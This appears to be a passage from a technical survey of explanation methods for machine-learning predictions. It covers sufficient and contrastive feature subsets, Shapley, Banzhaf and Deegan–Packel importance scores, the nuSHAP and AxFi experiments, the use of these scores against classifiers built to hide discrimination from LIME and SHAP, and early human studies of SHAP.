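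Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output an explanation along with its prediction. The network gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features with at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes each input twice, first in full and then with the features outside the subset altered. Training penalises wrong predictions, a change of prediction on the second pass, and large subsets.

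The second pass can set the other features to a baseline, draw them at random, or look for the small changes most likely to overturn the prediction. Each option corresponds to a different kind of sufficiency. The table gives results for the third kind, where each pixel could change by up to 0.12. Each cell shows the size of the subset as a share of the image, followed by the share of test images for which the prediction held.

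| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% | 119 s |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% | 267 s |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.46%, 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |

The ImageNet model is ResNet50, a widely used image network with about 25 million weights. Its accuracy fell by 4.7 per cent with the extra training, while accuracy fell by 2.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on MNIST.

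Speed is a clear advantage of the self-explaining networks, which output the subset along with the prediction. Their sufficiency figures are harder to interpret, because the other three methods explained networks with ordinary training. The self-explaining networks were trained on attacks against nearly every pixel, and this makes a network's predictions more stable no matter which few pixels stay fixed. Testing random subsets of the same size on the same network would show how much the choice of pixels matters.

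Because the same network selects the pixels and interprets them, it may also learn a code, choosing certain positions for a 3 and others for an 8. With random replacement on MNIST, the subsets averaged 0.65 per cent of the image, or about five pixels, and the prediction still held for 99.1 per cent of images. Few people could recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by noise. Camburu and colleagues had to rule out the same problem in their selector networks for beer reviews.

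Bassan and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million weights. For film reviews, its subsets contained 29 per cent of the text, and the prediction held for 98 per cent of reviews when a mask token replaced the rest. Carter and colleagues' method did about as well with 23 per cent of the text, but took 15 seconds per review instead of about a thousandth of a second. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the self-explaining network's predictions held for 96 per cent of inputs, compared with 49 per cent for Carter and colleagues' method, but its subsets were three times as large.

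A subset that passes one test of sufficiency often fails another. Anchors kept 1.1 per cent of the words in the film reviews. The prediction stayed the same for 89 per cent of reviews when random words replaced the other words, but for only 40 per cent when the mask token replaced them.

The two 2025 papers also seem to disagree about how reliable the older methods are. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* found that Anchors' subsets were sufficient for 25 per cent of MNIST images and 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* reports 97.5 and 86.5 per cent, even though it allowed much larger changes to the pixels. The networks differ, but the method of checking probably matters more. The first paper's verifier may fail to find a proof even when a subset is sufficient, so its figures may understate how often Anchors succeeds. The second paper uses an attack that searches for a counterexample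 and can miss one, so its figures may be too high.

### Subsets that people cannot recognise

A subset that is sufficient for a model can still explain little to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept the 5 per cent of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that remained longest in backward selection, about 51 of 1,024, and masked the rest. Three networks trained on full images classified these fragments almost as accurately as the originals; a ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8 per cent on the fragments and 95.2 per cent on full images. All three were, on average, slightly more confident about the fragments. Four people who saw 100 of the fragments identified 19.2 per cent of them, compared with roughly 94 per cent for full images.

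One explanation is that networks behave oddly on masked images, which are unlike anything in their training data. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the fragments alone. These networks reached 92 to 95 per cent accuracy on new fragments, while networks trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels reached 50 to 54 per cent. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the data.

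This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The software chose the pixels that most favoured the class the first network had predicted, so the new network could predict that class from the pixels' positions alone. The experiment does show that the original networks need very little of an image to make a confident prediction.

An exhaustive backward search over one ImageNet image would take about four billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues instead used the network's gradient to choose many pixels to mask at once. The resulting subsets contained 9 per cent of the image on average and often lay near its edges. The subset for a picture of a pizza followed the plate and the table, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky.

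Such a subset may correctly describe a bad model. If a network recognises traffic lights by the sky, an explanation that highlights the lamp would be misleading. Carter and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier work on beer reviews, where the sentences people marked as describing the aroma were often not enough to preserve the network's rating. Combining several networks produced larger subsets, as did training and testing with randomly missing pixels. These remedies change the model, whereas a search that favours subsets people can recognise would only hide the problem.

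The subsets found also depend on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search found pixels near the edges, while the original search found different ones. For one network, the original search often picked pixels along the bottom edge because of how the software broke ties. Both searches returned sufficient subsets, but a user who saw only one might attribute a pattern to the model when it came from the software. Listing every subset is rarely possible, as the example with 352,716 of them shows. One response is to compute scores that combine many subsets.

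### Guarantees for inputs that never occur

Strictly sufficient subsets are often large because they must guarantee the prediction even for inputs that would never occur in practice. For example, the pixels that explain why a model classifies an image as a handwritten 5 must guarantee that prediction even if all the other pixels are noise. Researchers have three main ways of weakening this requirement.

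Excluding impossible inputs can make a smaller subset sufficient. Suppose the bank's website rejects any form that lists a debt but no guarantor. Every high-income applicant whose form the website accepts then receives a loan, so high income alone is sufficient.

Such constraints can also bring in features that the model doesn't use. If everyone with a gold card has a high income, then having the card and no debt guarantees a loan, and so does having the card and a guarantor. The applicant now has four minimal subsets instead of two, and two of the four include the card, which the program doesn't use. As with conditional Shapley values, the result is more useful for finding proxies than for learning what the program does.

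Probabilistic sufficiency gives unlikely inputs little weight, but the deletion algorithm may then return a subset that isn't minimal. A subset can also be small only because the analyst chose a distribution that rarely produces the inputs that would change the prediction.

The third approach limits how far the free features can move. A sufficient subset still stays sufficient when more features are fixed, so the deletion algorithm works as before, but the limit largely determines which subset it finds. If a network's output changes smoothly and the instance isn't exactly on the boundary between two classes, a small enough limit makes the empty set sufficient.

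*Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses a limit of 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, and the guarantee covers no image that such a file could store except the original. Bassan and colleagues chose the small limit because the network was not very robust. The subsets still contained 308 pixels on average when time ran out. Some of those pixels had probably not yet been tested, and others may have stayed fixed because the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove they could be left out.

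### Adding what is necessary

A sufficient subset shows why the applicant got her loan, but not directly which features could have led to a rejection had they been different. Contrastive explanations identify those features, and the deletion algorithm can find these explanations if it runs in the opposite direction. It starts with every feature free and fixes one at a time, leaving it fixed only if the prediction can still change.

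For the approved applicant, the algorithm might fix income first. A debt and no guarantor could still lead to a rejection, so income stays fixed. Fixing either the debt record or the guarantor as well would guarantee the loan, so both stay free. The contrastive explanation is therefore {debt record, guarantor}. Fixing those two features first instead gives {income}.

Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, any subset that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation is sufficient in the strict sense. This is because, if a subset is insufficient, changing some features outside it can change the prediction, and those features contain a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the subset. The contrastive explanations {income} and {debt record, guarantor} therefore determine both sufficient pairs, {income, debt record} and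 {income, guarantor}.

A solver can use this link to find a smallest sufficient subset. It first tests the empty set, which fails and might yield the contrastive explanation {income}. It then tests {income}, the smallest set that includes a feature from this explanation. That test also fails and yields a second explanation, {debt record, guarantor}. A smallest set that includes a feature from both explanations is {income, debt record}, which passes. No smaller subset could have passed, because it would have missed one of the two explanations. The method can still take very long for large models, since they may have a huge number of contrastive explanations.

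This link also helps with the arbitrary choice among subsets. A feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when changing it alone can overturn the prediction. Checking each feature once is therefore enough to tell the applicant that her income was indispensable, without listing all the subsets.

Watson and colleagues argue for using necessity and sufficiency together, and both can be a matter of degree. Suppose all eight loan forms are equally common. Of the applicants with a high income, 3/4 are approved, and every approved applicant has a high income. Applicants with a high income and no debt are always approved, but they make up only 2/3 of approved applicants. High income alone is therefore the more necessary explanation, while high income with no debt is more sufficient. A user needs both figures to see this tradeoff.

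The combined search in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* is most useful when any one of several features would be enough for a model's prediction. Suppose an office accepts any one of five identity documents, and an applicant submits all five. One document is sufficient, but the decision would change only if all five were removed. A search for a subset that is both sufficient and necessary therefore returns all five, which reveals the redundancy but makes the explanation longer.

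The combination doesn't solve every problem. With a baseline of zeros, {high income, no debt} and {high income, guarantor} are each sufficient and necessary for the loan, so the choice between them remains arbitrary. In the beer review where a good smell and a bad taste cancel, "amazing" and "appearance" are also sufficient and necessary, because those two words alone give the full score and removing them brings it to zero. The explanation therefore still leaves out the cancellation.

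## Importance scores built from sufficient subsets

One prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets, and a user who sees only one of them can't tell how the features outside it compare with those inside. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three minimal sufficient subsets (abductive explanations): her age with her purpose, her credit score alone, and her bank balance alone. If she sees only the first, she won't learn that her credit score was enough by itself. The full list would show this, but for some models it is far too long to read, so the paper combines the whole list into one score per feature.

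### Counting the subsets

Suppose a bank approves anyone who owns a house (a), and also anyone who has a job, savings and a reference (b, c and d). An applicant with all four has two abductive explanations, {a} and {b, c, d}. We can score her features by counting in several ways:

- *Formal feature attribution*, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed in 2023, is the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature. Each of the four features is in one of the two explanations and gets 1/2.
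- The *Holler–Packel index*, which comes from the study of voting power, is the number of explanations that contain the feature. It ranks features in the same order as formal feature attribution. Each feature here scores 1, or 1/4 if we scale the scores to add up to 1.
- The *Deegan–Packel index* gives each explanation one point, which its members share equally. After division by the number of explanations, a gets 1/2 and the others get 1/6 each. Yu and colleagues call this version weighted formal feature attribution.
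- The *responsibility index* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. It gives a 1 and the others 1/3 each.

The first two scores give the house and the reference equal importance, although the house is sufficient by itself and the reference needs two other features. They can also rank a feature that is sufficient by itself below features that are not. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prediction with the explanations {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Features 2 to 5 are each in two explanations and feature 1 is in only one, so counting explanations ranks feature 1 below those four.

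### The sufficiency game

Létoffé and colleagues also draw on Shapley and Shubik's committees. They treat a subset of features as a coalition that wins if it is sufficient in the strict sense. In the resulting *sufficiency game*, the value function v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature is *critical* to an insufficient subset if adding it makes the subset sufficient.

A feature's Shapley value in this game is the probability that it completes a sufficient subset when we fix the features one at a time in random order. The house completes one unless it comes last, so its Shapley value is 3/4. The job completes one only if it comes third and the house comes last, so its Shapley value is 1/12. The savings and the reference each have the same value as the job.

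The *Banzhaf index* replaces the random order with coin tosses. To score a feature, we toss a fair coin for each of the other features to decide whether to fix it, and the index is the probability that the feature we are scoring is critical. The house is critical unless we fix all three other features, so it gets 7/8. The job is critical only if we fix the savings and the reference but not the house, so it gets 1/8, as do the savings and the reference. The four scores add up to 10/8, so they aren't shares of a total.

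The table also gives the scores for the approved loan applicant from earlier, whose explanations are {income, no debt} and {income, guarantor}.

| Score | House | Job, savings, reference (each) | High income | No debt, guarantor (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Holler–Packel, scaled | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
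| Responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley | 3/4 | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | 7/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The Shapley values for the loan are the same as with a baseline of zeros, because the two value functions are equal for this monotone program.

Unanimity games show how Deegan–Packel differs from Shapley. Before the final division, Deegan–Packel adds up one unanimity game for each explanation, so a subset that contains both explanations is worth 2, but it is worth only 1 in the sufficiency game. Shapley corrects for this by adding a game worth −1 on all four features, which takes 1/4 from each of them. The Shapley value is therefore 1 − 1/4 for the house and 1/3 − 1/4 for each of the other features.

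Irrelevant features always score 0 in the sufficiency game. Every sufficient subset contains an abductive explanation, and an irrelevant feature is in none of these explanations, so adding it never makes an insufficient subset sufficient. A relevant feature always has a positive exact score, because it completes at least one abductive explanation and adding a feature never makes a sufficient subset insufficient.

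This removes the mismatches that Huang and Marques-Silva found with average outputs. In the alarm example, each quiet sensor gets 1/3 and the maintenance switch gets 0. In the example of the lender with two branches, credit report B gets 2/3, and 1/6 each goes to report A and the branch, which previously scored 0. The numbers attached to classes no longer matter, since the game depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

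The scores can also differ between two features that are both relevant. For one meningitis patient, petechiae alone were enough to determine the output, while the area where the patient lived mattered only together with three other features. If those are the patient's only two explanations, petechiae score 4/5 and the area scores 1/20.

### Choosing among the scores

Biradar and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for each of their three indices. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel share the first three axioms: irrelevant features get 0, renumbering the features doesn't change their scores, and a feature's score can't fall if it keeps all its explanations. The two indices differ only in the total that the scores must add up to. For Deegan–Packel the total is the number of explanations, and for Holler–Packel it is the sum of the explanations' sizes. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer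 either index, since an analyst picks one by picking the total.

The responsibility index needs different axioms. A feature can't score less than another whose smallest explanation is longer, and a feature scores 1 if its only explanation contains no other features. If we merge several relevant features into one, the merged feature can't score more than the sum of their scores. For example, merging the debt record and the guarantor leaves one explanation with two members, so the merged feature scores 1/2, while the separate features scored 1/2 each, or 1 in total.

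Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can satisfy the three shared axioms and always add up to 1 across features. If {a} is the only explanation of a prediction, a must score 1. If another prediction has the explanations {a} and {b}, {a} is still an explanation, so a must score at least 1. The same argument applies to b, so the total is at least 2.

The Shapley values of the sufficiency game always add up to 1, so they must break one of these axioms. The house would score 1 if it were the only route to approval, but it scores 3/4 because the job, savings and reference together provide another. Létoffé and colleagues list "minimal monotonicity" among the properties this Shapley value satisfies, but their version compares two features of the same prediction, while the axiom in the impossibility proof compares one feature across two predictions. Their version requires the job to score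 at least as much as the savings if every explanation containing the savings also contains the job.

A second route to approval should make the house less important if the applicant wants to know how much the decision depended on the house, but not if she only wants to know whether the house was enough for approval.

The two papers also disagree about symmetry. Biradar and colleagues say their indices satisfy it, while Létoffé and colleagues say the general formulas behind those indices don't. Létoffé and colleagues require interchangeable features to have equal scores in every game, and their counterexample uses a value function other than sufficiency. In the sufficiency game, interchangeable features belong to matching explanations, so they have equal values under all six scores.

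A stronger argument for Shapley and Banzhaf concerns contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features that could change the prediction. These carry the same information as the abductive explanations, but counting them can produce a different ranking. Suppose a bank requires a high income and either no debt or both a guarantor and collateral. An applicant who meets all four conditions has two abductive explanations and three contrastive ones:

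| Score | Explanations used | Income | No debt | Guarantor, collateral (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations | {income, no debt}, {income, guarantor, collateral} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of explanations | {income}, {no debt, guarantor}, {no debt, collateral} | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Deegan–Packel | abductive | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Deegan–Packel | contrastive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Shapley | either | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

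Income ranks first when we count abductive explanations, but the debt record ranks first when we count contrastive ones. The Shapley value is the same either way because, as we fix features in any order, one of them completes a sufficient subset. If we then free the features in reverse order, that same feature is the first whose release allows the prediction to change. An order and its reverse are equally likely, so the probabilities match. Létoffé and colleagues prove this for both Shapley and Banzhaf values.

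The responsibility index depends on this choice too. Income and the debt record both score 1/2 when the index is computed from abductive explanations, but income scores 1 when it is computed from contrastive ones, while the debt record stays at 1/2. (Létoffé and colleagues print different values, which don't fit their definition, but they correctly conclude that the ranking changes.) The contrastive version corresponds to the older measure of causal responsibility that the index is named after.

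Some of the disagreements are matters of taste. In another example from Létoffé and colleagues, the explanations are {1, 8} and every set that combines feature 2 with two of the features 3 to 7. (The printed list repeats one of these ten sets and omits another.) The responsibility index gives 1/2 to feature 1 and 1/3 to feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues think feature 2 should clearly rank higher, as it does by Shapley value, with 5/14 to feature 1's 4/21. But a user who wants the shortest reason for the prediction has good reason to prefer features 1 and 8.

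Deegan–Packel also ranks feature 2 first in this example, but it ranks feature 3 above feature 1. Feature 3 scores 4/33, well above feature 1's 1/22, because it is in four explanations. The Shapley values give the opposite order, with 11/210 for feature 3 and 4/21 for feature 1. Feature 3 isn't often critical, because its four explanations are nearly identical and features 3 to 7 can easily replace one another.

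Létoffé and colleagues suggest another measure, the share of all possible inputs that match at least one explanation containing the feature. If the fields are yes-or-no, the house scores 1/2 and the job scores 1/8. Like the coverage of an anchor, this score reflects how widely the reasons for the decision apply. Each of these scores is a reasonable definition of importance, so an analyst who reports one should say which.

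### What the scores leave out

The sufficiency game has no negative scores. For the rejected loan applicant, income scores 1 and her debt record and guarantor each score 0, so the scores don't show that her debt record and guarantor counted in her favour.

The game also doesn't measure the size of an effect. For the bank whose model outputs 0.9 for high income alone and 1 for high income with either other feature, income scores 2/3 and the other features score 1/6 each if the output has to stay at exactly 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, income scores 1 and the others score 0. Neither set of scores shows that income provides nine-tenths of the output.

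Subsets that are nearly sufficient get no credit. If 96 per cent of applicants with a high income get a loan, income alone is still insufficient, so its value is 0, the same as if only 1 per cent got one. Létoffé and colleagues describe an alternative in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same. This value doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered, but it can again give irrelevant features non-zero scores. With these two value functions, an analyst therefore has to choose between giving credit for near-sufficiency and guaranteeing that irrelevant features score zero.

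A list of scores also doesn't show which features are sufficient together. If one prediction has the explanations {a, b} and {c, d} and another has {a, c} and {b, d}, all six rules give the four features equal scores in both cases. A user has to see the subsets to know whether a and b are enough.

### The nuSHAP experiment

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a prototype called nuSHAP that estimates the Shapley values of the sufficiency game by permutation sampling. They compared its rankings with those of the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on the MNIST handwritten digits. The models included logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted trees and convolutional neural networks. They explained 50 randomly chosen instances from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST.

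Because strict checks would take too long, nuSHAP looks for counterexamples only in a sample of inputs. To compare it fairly with SHAP, Marques-Silva and colleagues recorded the inputs that SHAP had generated and gave nuSHAP the same ones.

They measured agreement by *rank-biased overlap*, a weighted sum of the shares of features that two rankings have in common in first place, in the top two, and so on down to the top five. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Two identical rankings score 0.97 rather than 1 because the weights stop at fifth place. Swapping the top two features in otherwise identical rankings lowers the score to 0.47, and rankings that share only their first feature score 0.69.

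The table gives the mean overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by score and when they are ranked by the score's absolute value. The last column is the average overlap between two random rankings, calculated from the definition.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP by score | SHAP by absolute size | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
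| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0 | at most 0.06 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores, which is right for MNIST but too strong for the other datasets, where the overlap is clearly higher than chance. The overlap can't reach 1 with these weights, although they find it surprising that it never does. On iris, which has only four features, identical rankings score 0.94, and at least one instance reached that value.

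The disagreement is still large, and estimation error in SHAP can't explain all of it. On iris, mux6, corral and adult, SHAP evaluated every subset. For mux6 and corral, the samples also contained almost all of the 64 possible inputs, so nuSHAP's sufficiency checks were nearly exact, yet the average overlap on corral was only 0.53. Most of that gap must come from the different value functions or from ties. Marques-Silva and colleagues give no rule for ordering tied features, and all irrelevant features tie at 0, so the lower places in a top five can be arbitrary.

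The results for the larger datasets are harder to interpret. The MNIST samples contained about 2,900 images per explanation. If each fixed pixel ruled out half of the remaining counterexamples, 12 pixels would rule out all of them. Kar and colleagues needed hundreds of pixels to guarantee a prediction on the ten-digit task for every possible image, though their network was different. Sufficiency on the sample is therefore a much weaker condition than sufficiency for the model.

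The overlap measure is also harsh on images. Neighbouring pixels often carry almost the same information, but two rankings get no credit for agreement if one picks a pixel and the other picks its neighbour. The precision of the estimates could matter too. Marques-Silva and colleagues allowed a sampling error of 0.0015, which is larger than the average pixel's score of 0.0013 (784 scores that add up to 1). The actual errors for such small scores are probably lower, but the guarantee alone doesn't establish the order of the pixels.

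Checking only a sample also weakens the guarantee that irrelevant features score 0, and it can give relevant features a score of 0. If the sample contains no counterexample to high income alone being sufficient, the debt record and guarantor score 0 although both are relevant. If the sample consists of real customers, who hold a gold card exactly when they have a high income, the card can replace income in both explanations, and all four features score 1/4 even though the model never uses the card.

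The experiment partly avoids the gold-card problem because SHAP's inputs mix values from the instance with values from other records. Some of these inputs would combine the card with a low income. But Marques-Silva and colleagues also suggest using the original dataset as the sample, which would not rule out substitutes like the gold card.

On the tabular datasets, nuSHAP took an average of 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per explanation, and SHAP took from under 0.1 to 28 seconds. On MNIST, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. However, nuSHAP used inputs that SHAP had already generated, so its times don't show how long it would take to produce an explanation from scratch.

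Low overlap shows that the two methods disagree, but not which ranking is right. Marques-Silva and colleagues take sufficiency as the standard, so they call SHAP's rankings misleading. Someone who wants to know how each feature shifts the average output could use the same numbers to call nuSHAP's rankings misleading. To decide between the two methods, we need a model whose reasoning we know, or a task on which the explanations can succeed or fail.

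### Models built to hide discrimination

Biradar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the deceptive models of Slack and colleagues. These models try to detect whether an input is real or artificial, then use only a sensitive feature to decide real cases and harmless decoy features to decide artificial ones. LIME and SHAP tend to pick out the decoys as important.

The test used two datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, with race as the sensitive feature. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, with gender as the sensitive feature. Biradar and colleagues computed every abductive explanation for each test case and then ranked the features. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of cases in which the sensitive feature came first, and the second is the share in which a decoy did. The two can add up to more than 100 per cent because features can tie for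 first. COMPAS had two decoys, and the table gives the figure for one.

| Score | COMPAS, attack on LIME | COMPAS, attack on SHAP | German Credit, attack on LIME | German Credit, attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked method | 0%, 49% | 42%, 25% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 96% |
| Responsibility | 92%, 60% | 95%, 61% | 100%, 46% | 93%, 55% |
| Holler–Packel | 85%, 16% | 87%, 15% | 100%, 0% | 87%, 17% |
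| Deegan–Packel | 85%, 16% | 87%, 15% | 100%, 0% | 87%, 17% |

All three indices exposed the discrimination far more often than LIME or SHAP. Biradar and colleagues report that the exceptions on COMPAS were people the model had mistaken for artificial inputs, so the model did use the decoys in those cases.

The responsibility index found the sensitive feature most often but frequently ranked a decoy equal to it, probably because the strict test also covers artificial inputs. If the rule based on race and the rule based on the decoys would give a defendant the same decision, fixing race and the decoys guarantees that decision whichever rule the model applies. Race and the decoys then belong to the same explanation, and an index based only on the explanation's size can't separate them. The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices separate them better because race also appears in other explanations.

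This is better evidence for subset-based scores than low overlap with SHAP, because the main reason for each decision was known. But Slack and colleagues designed the models to fool LIME and SHAP, so the test doesn't show that the indices would do better on models built without that aim.

### Credit for nearly sufficient subsets

In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) try to give insufficient subsets some credit without giving any to irrelevant features. They define the value of a subset as the number of adversarial examples it rules out, divided by the number of contrastive explanations. Each adversarial example they count alters exactly the features of one contrastive explanation, and a subset rules it out if it fixes at least one of those features.

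Each contrastive explanation Y then contributes separately to the scores. If Y accounts for w(Y) adversarial examples and has |Y| members, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = (1/n) Σ w(Y) / |Y|,

where the sum runs over the contrastive explanations that contain i. The Banzhaf version divides by 2^(|Y| − 1) instead of |Y|. Huang and colleagues call both of these scores AxFi.

In one example, a prediction depends on three features, and fixing any two of them is sufficient. The sufficiency game gives each feature 1/3. But the contrastive explanations {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} account for 1, 4 and 2 adversarial examples, respectively. The AxFi scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 ranks first because fixing it rules out six of the seven adversarial examples.

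Irrelevant features still score 0 and relevant ones score more than 0, but the scores now depend on how many values each feature can take. Suppose the debt and guarantor fields on the loan form had several possible values, and five ways of changing both fields turned the approval into a rejection, but only one change to income did. Income would then score 1/2 and the debt record 5/4, so the debt record would rank higher even though income is in every abductive explanation. The software uses the proportion of inputs that change the prediction instead of the number, which should reduce this effect.

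Decision trees can have far fewer contrastive explanations than abductive ones. Huang and colleagues describe a tree with 2k contrastive explanations and 2^k abductive ones. With k = 20, AxFi would require listing 40 explanations, while formal feature attribution would require more than a million. In their tests, AxFi took less than a hundredth of a second on average for each decision tree. For boosted trees trained on the Vehicle dataset, AxFi took 493 seconds, Deegan–Packel took 433, and SHAP took 0.001.

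They also compared the rankings on 50 instances from each of ten datasets, using the same overlap measure as in the nuSHAP experiment. The table gives the mean overlaps for the Shapley version of AxFi, with SHAP's features ranked by absolute value.

| Dataset | Model | Deegan–Packel and SHAP | AxFi and SHAP | Deegan–Packel and AxFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Classification tree | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
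| COMPAS | Classification tree | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Recidivism | Classification tree | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Auto-MPG | Regression tree | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Boston House Prices | Regression tree | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Diabetes | Boosted trees | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Vehicle | Boosted trees | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Wine-Recognition | Boosted trees | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Openstack | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
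| Qt | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The two subset-based scores, AxFi and Deegan–Packel, usually agree with each other more than with SHAP, but on Auto-MPG and Vehicle, Deegan–Packel agrees with SHAP more than with AxFi. Both subset-based scores give irrelevant features 0, so they differ in how they rank the relevant ones. Low overlap with SHAP is therefore not by itself evidence against SHAP, because two scores with the same guarantee can differ just as much. The Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi are nearly interchangeable. Their mean overlap is at least 0.95 on every dataset except Vehicle, where it is 0.83.

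Marques-Silva (2026) keeps the strict definition of sufficiency in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a July talk subtitled "From SHAP to nuSHAP". In one example, a decision tree with four features makes a prediction whose abductive explanations are {1, 4} and {3, 4}. The sufficiency game gives feature 4 a score of 2/3, features 1 and 3 scores of 1/6 each, and feature 2 a score of 0, although the tree tests it for some inputs.

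According to the talk, finding a single abductive explanation as of 2022 was hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees, and hard in both for neural networks. A score that needs every explanation, or thousands of sufficiency checks, is even harder to compute exactly, so for large networks it has to rely on sampled checks like those in nuSHAP.

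## What studies with people show

Researchers can test whether explanations are useful by measuring how much they improve people's ability to predict a model's output, spot its mistakes or make decisions with it. Many studies instead ask people whether an explanation feels natural, clear or trustworthy. These ratings are easier to collect, but people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

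### Dividing the profit among three men

Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP partly by arguing that it matches how people assign credit. In their 2017 study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a story about three men who together earn one dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. One man gets five right, another gets four and the last gets none, so the profit is $5. The workers most often divided it into $3, $2 and $0, respectively.

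These are the Shapley values. The man with no correct answers never raises the profit, so he gets nothing, and only the order of the other two matters. If the top scorer joins before the runner-up, he adds $5 and the runner-up adds nothing. If the runner-up joins first, he adds $4 and the top scorer adds the remaining $1. The averages are (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for the top scorer and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for the runner-up. People can reach the same answer without thinking about orders, by splitting the first $4 equally between the two men who could each have earned it and giving the last dollar to the only man who could.

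With a baseline of zeros, the minimal sufficient subset contains only the top scorer, because his five answers earn the full $5. A figure caption in Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the number of participants, 52, and describes the Shapley split as their most common answer, but doesn't give the number who chose it. The same caption appears in the first preprint, from May 2017. Camburu and colleagues, who object to treating the Shapley split as the only right one, wrongly write that all the participants chose it and that Lundberg and Lee don't give the number of participants. Their complaint that the instructions are missing is fairer, because the paper only summarises the story.

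The story may have biased the workers toward the Shapley answer. Dividing money among people raises questions of fairness, which Shapley's formula addresses, but a model's features have no claim to a fair share. The workers also had to divide the credit, so they had no reason to consider which of the men were enough to earn the profit.

Another 30 people explained a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers in the two tasks agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a neural network. But anyone who splits a score of 2 equally between two symptoms gets the Shapley values, so agreement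 on this task is little evidence that people average over orders.

Lundberg and his colleagues ran a similar test in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). They showed 34 people a decision tree that used fever and cough to score the risk of a disease. The participants most often gave the two symptoms equal credit, as SHAP does. Some gave more credit to fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer gave more to cough.

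In all these tasks, the participants knew the model's rules. Their answers show that many people find the Shapley split natural for very simple models, but they don't show that SHAP would help someone who doesn't know the rules.

### Predicting what a model will do

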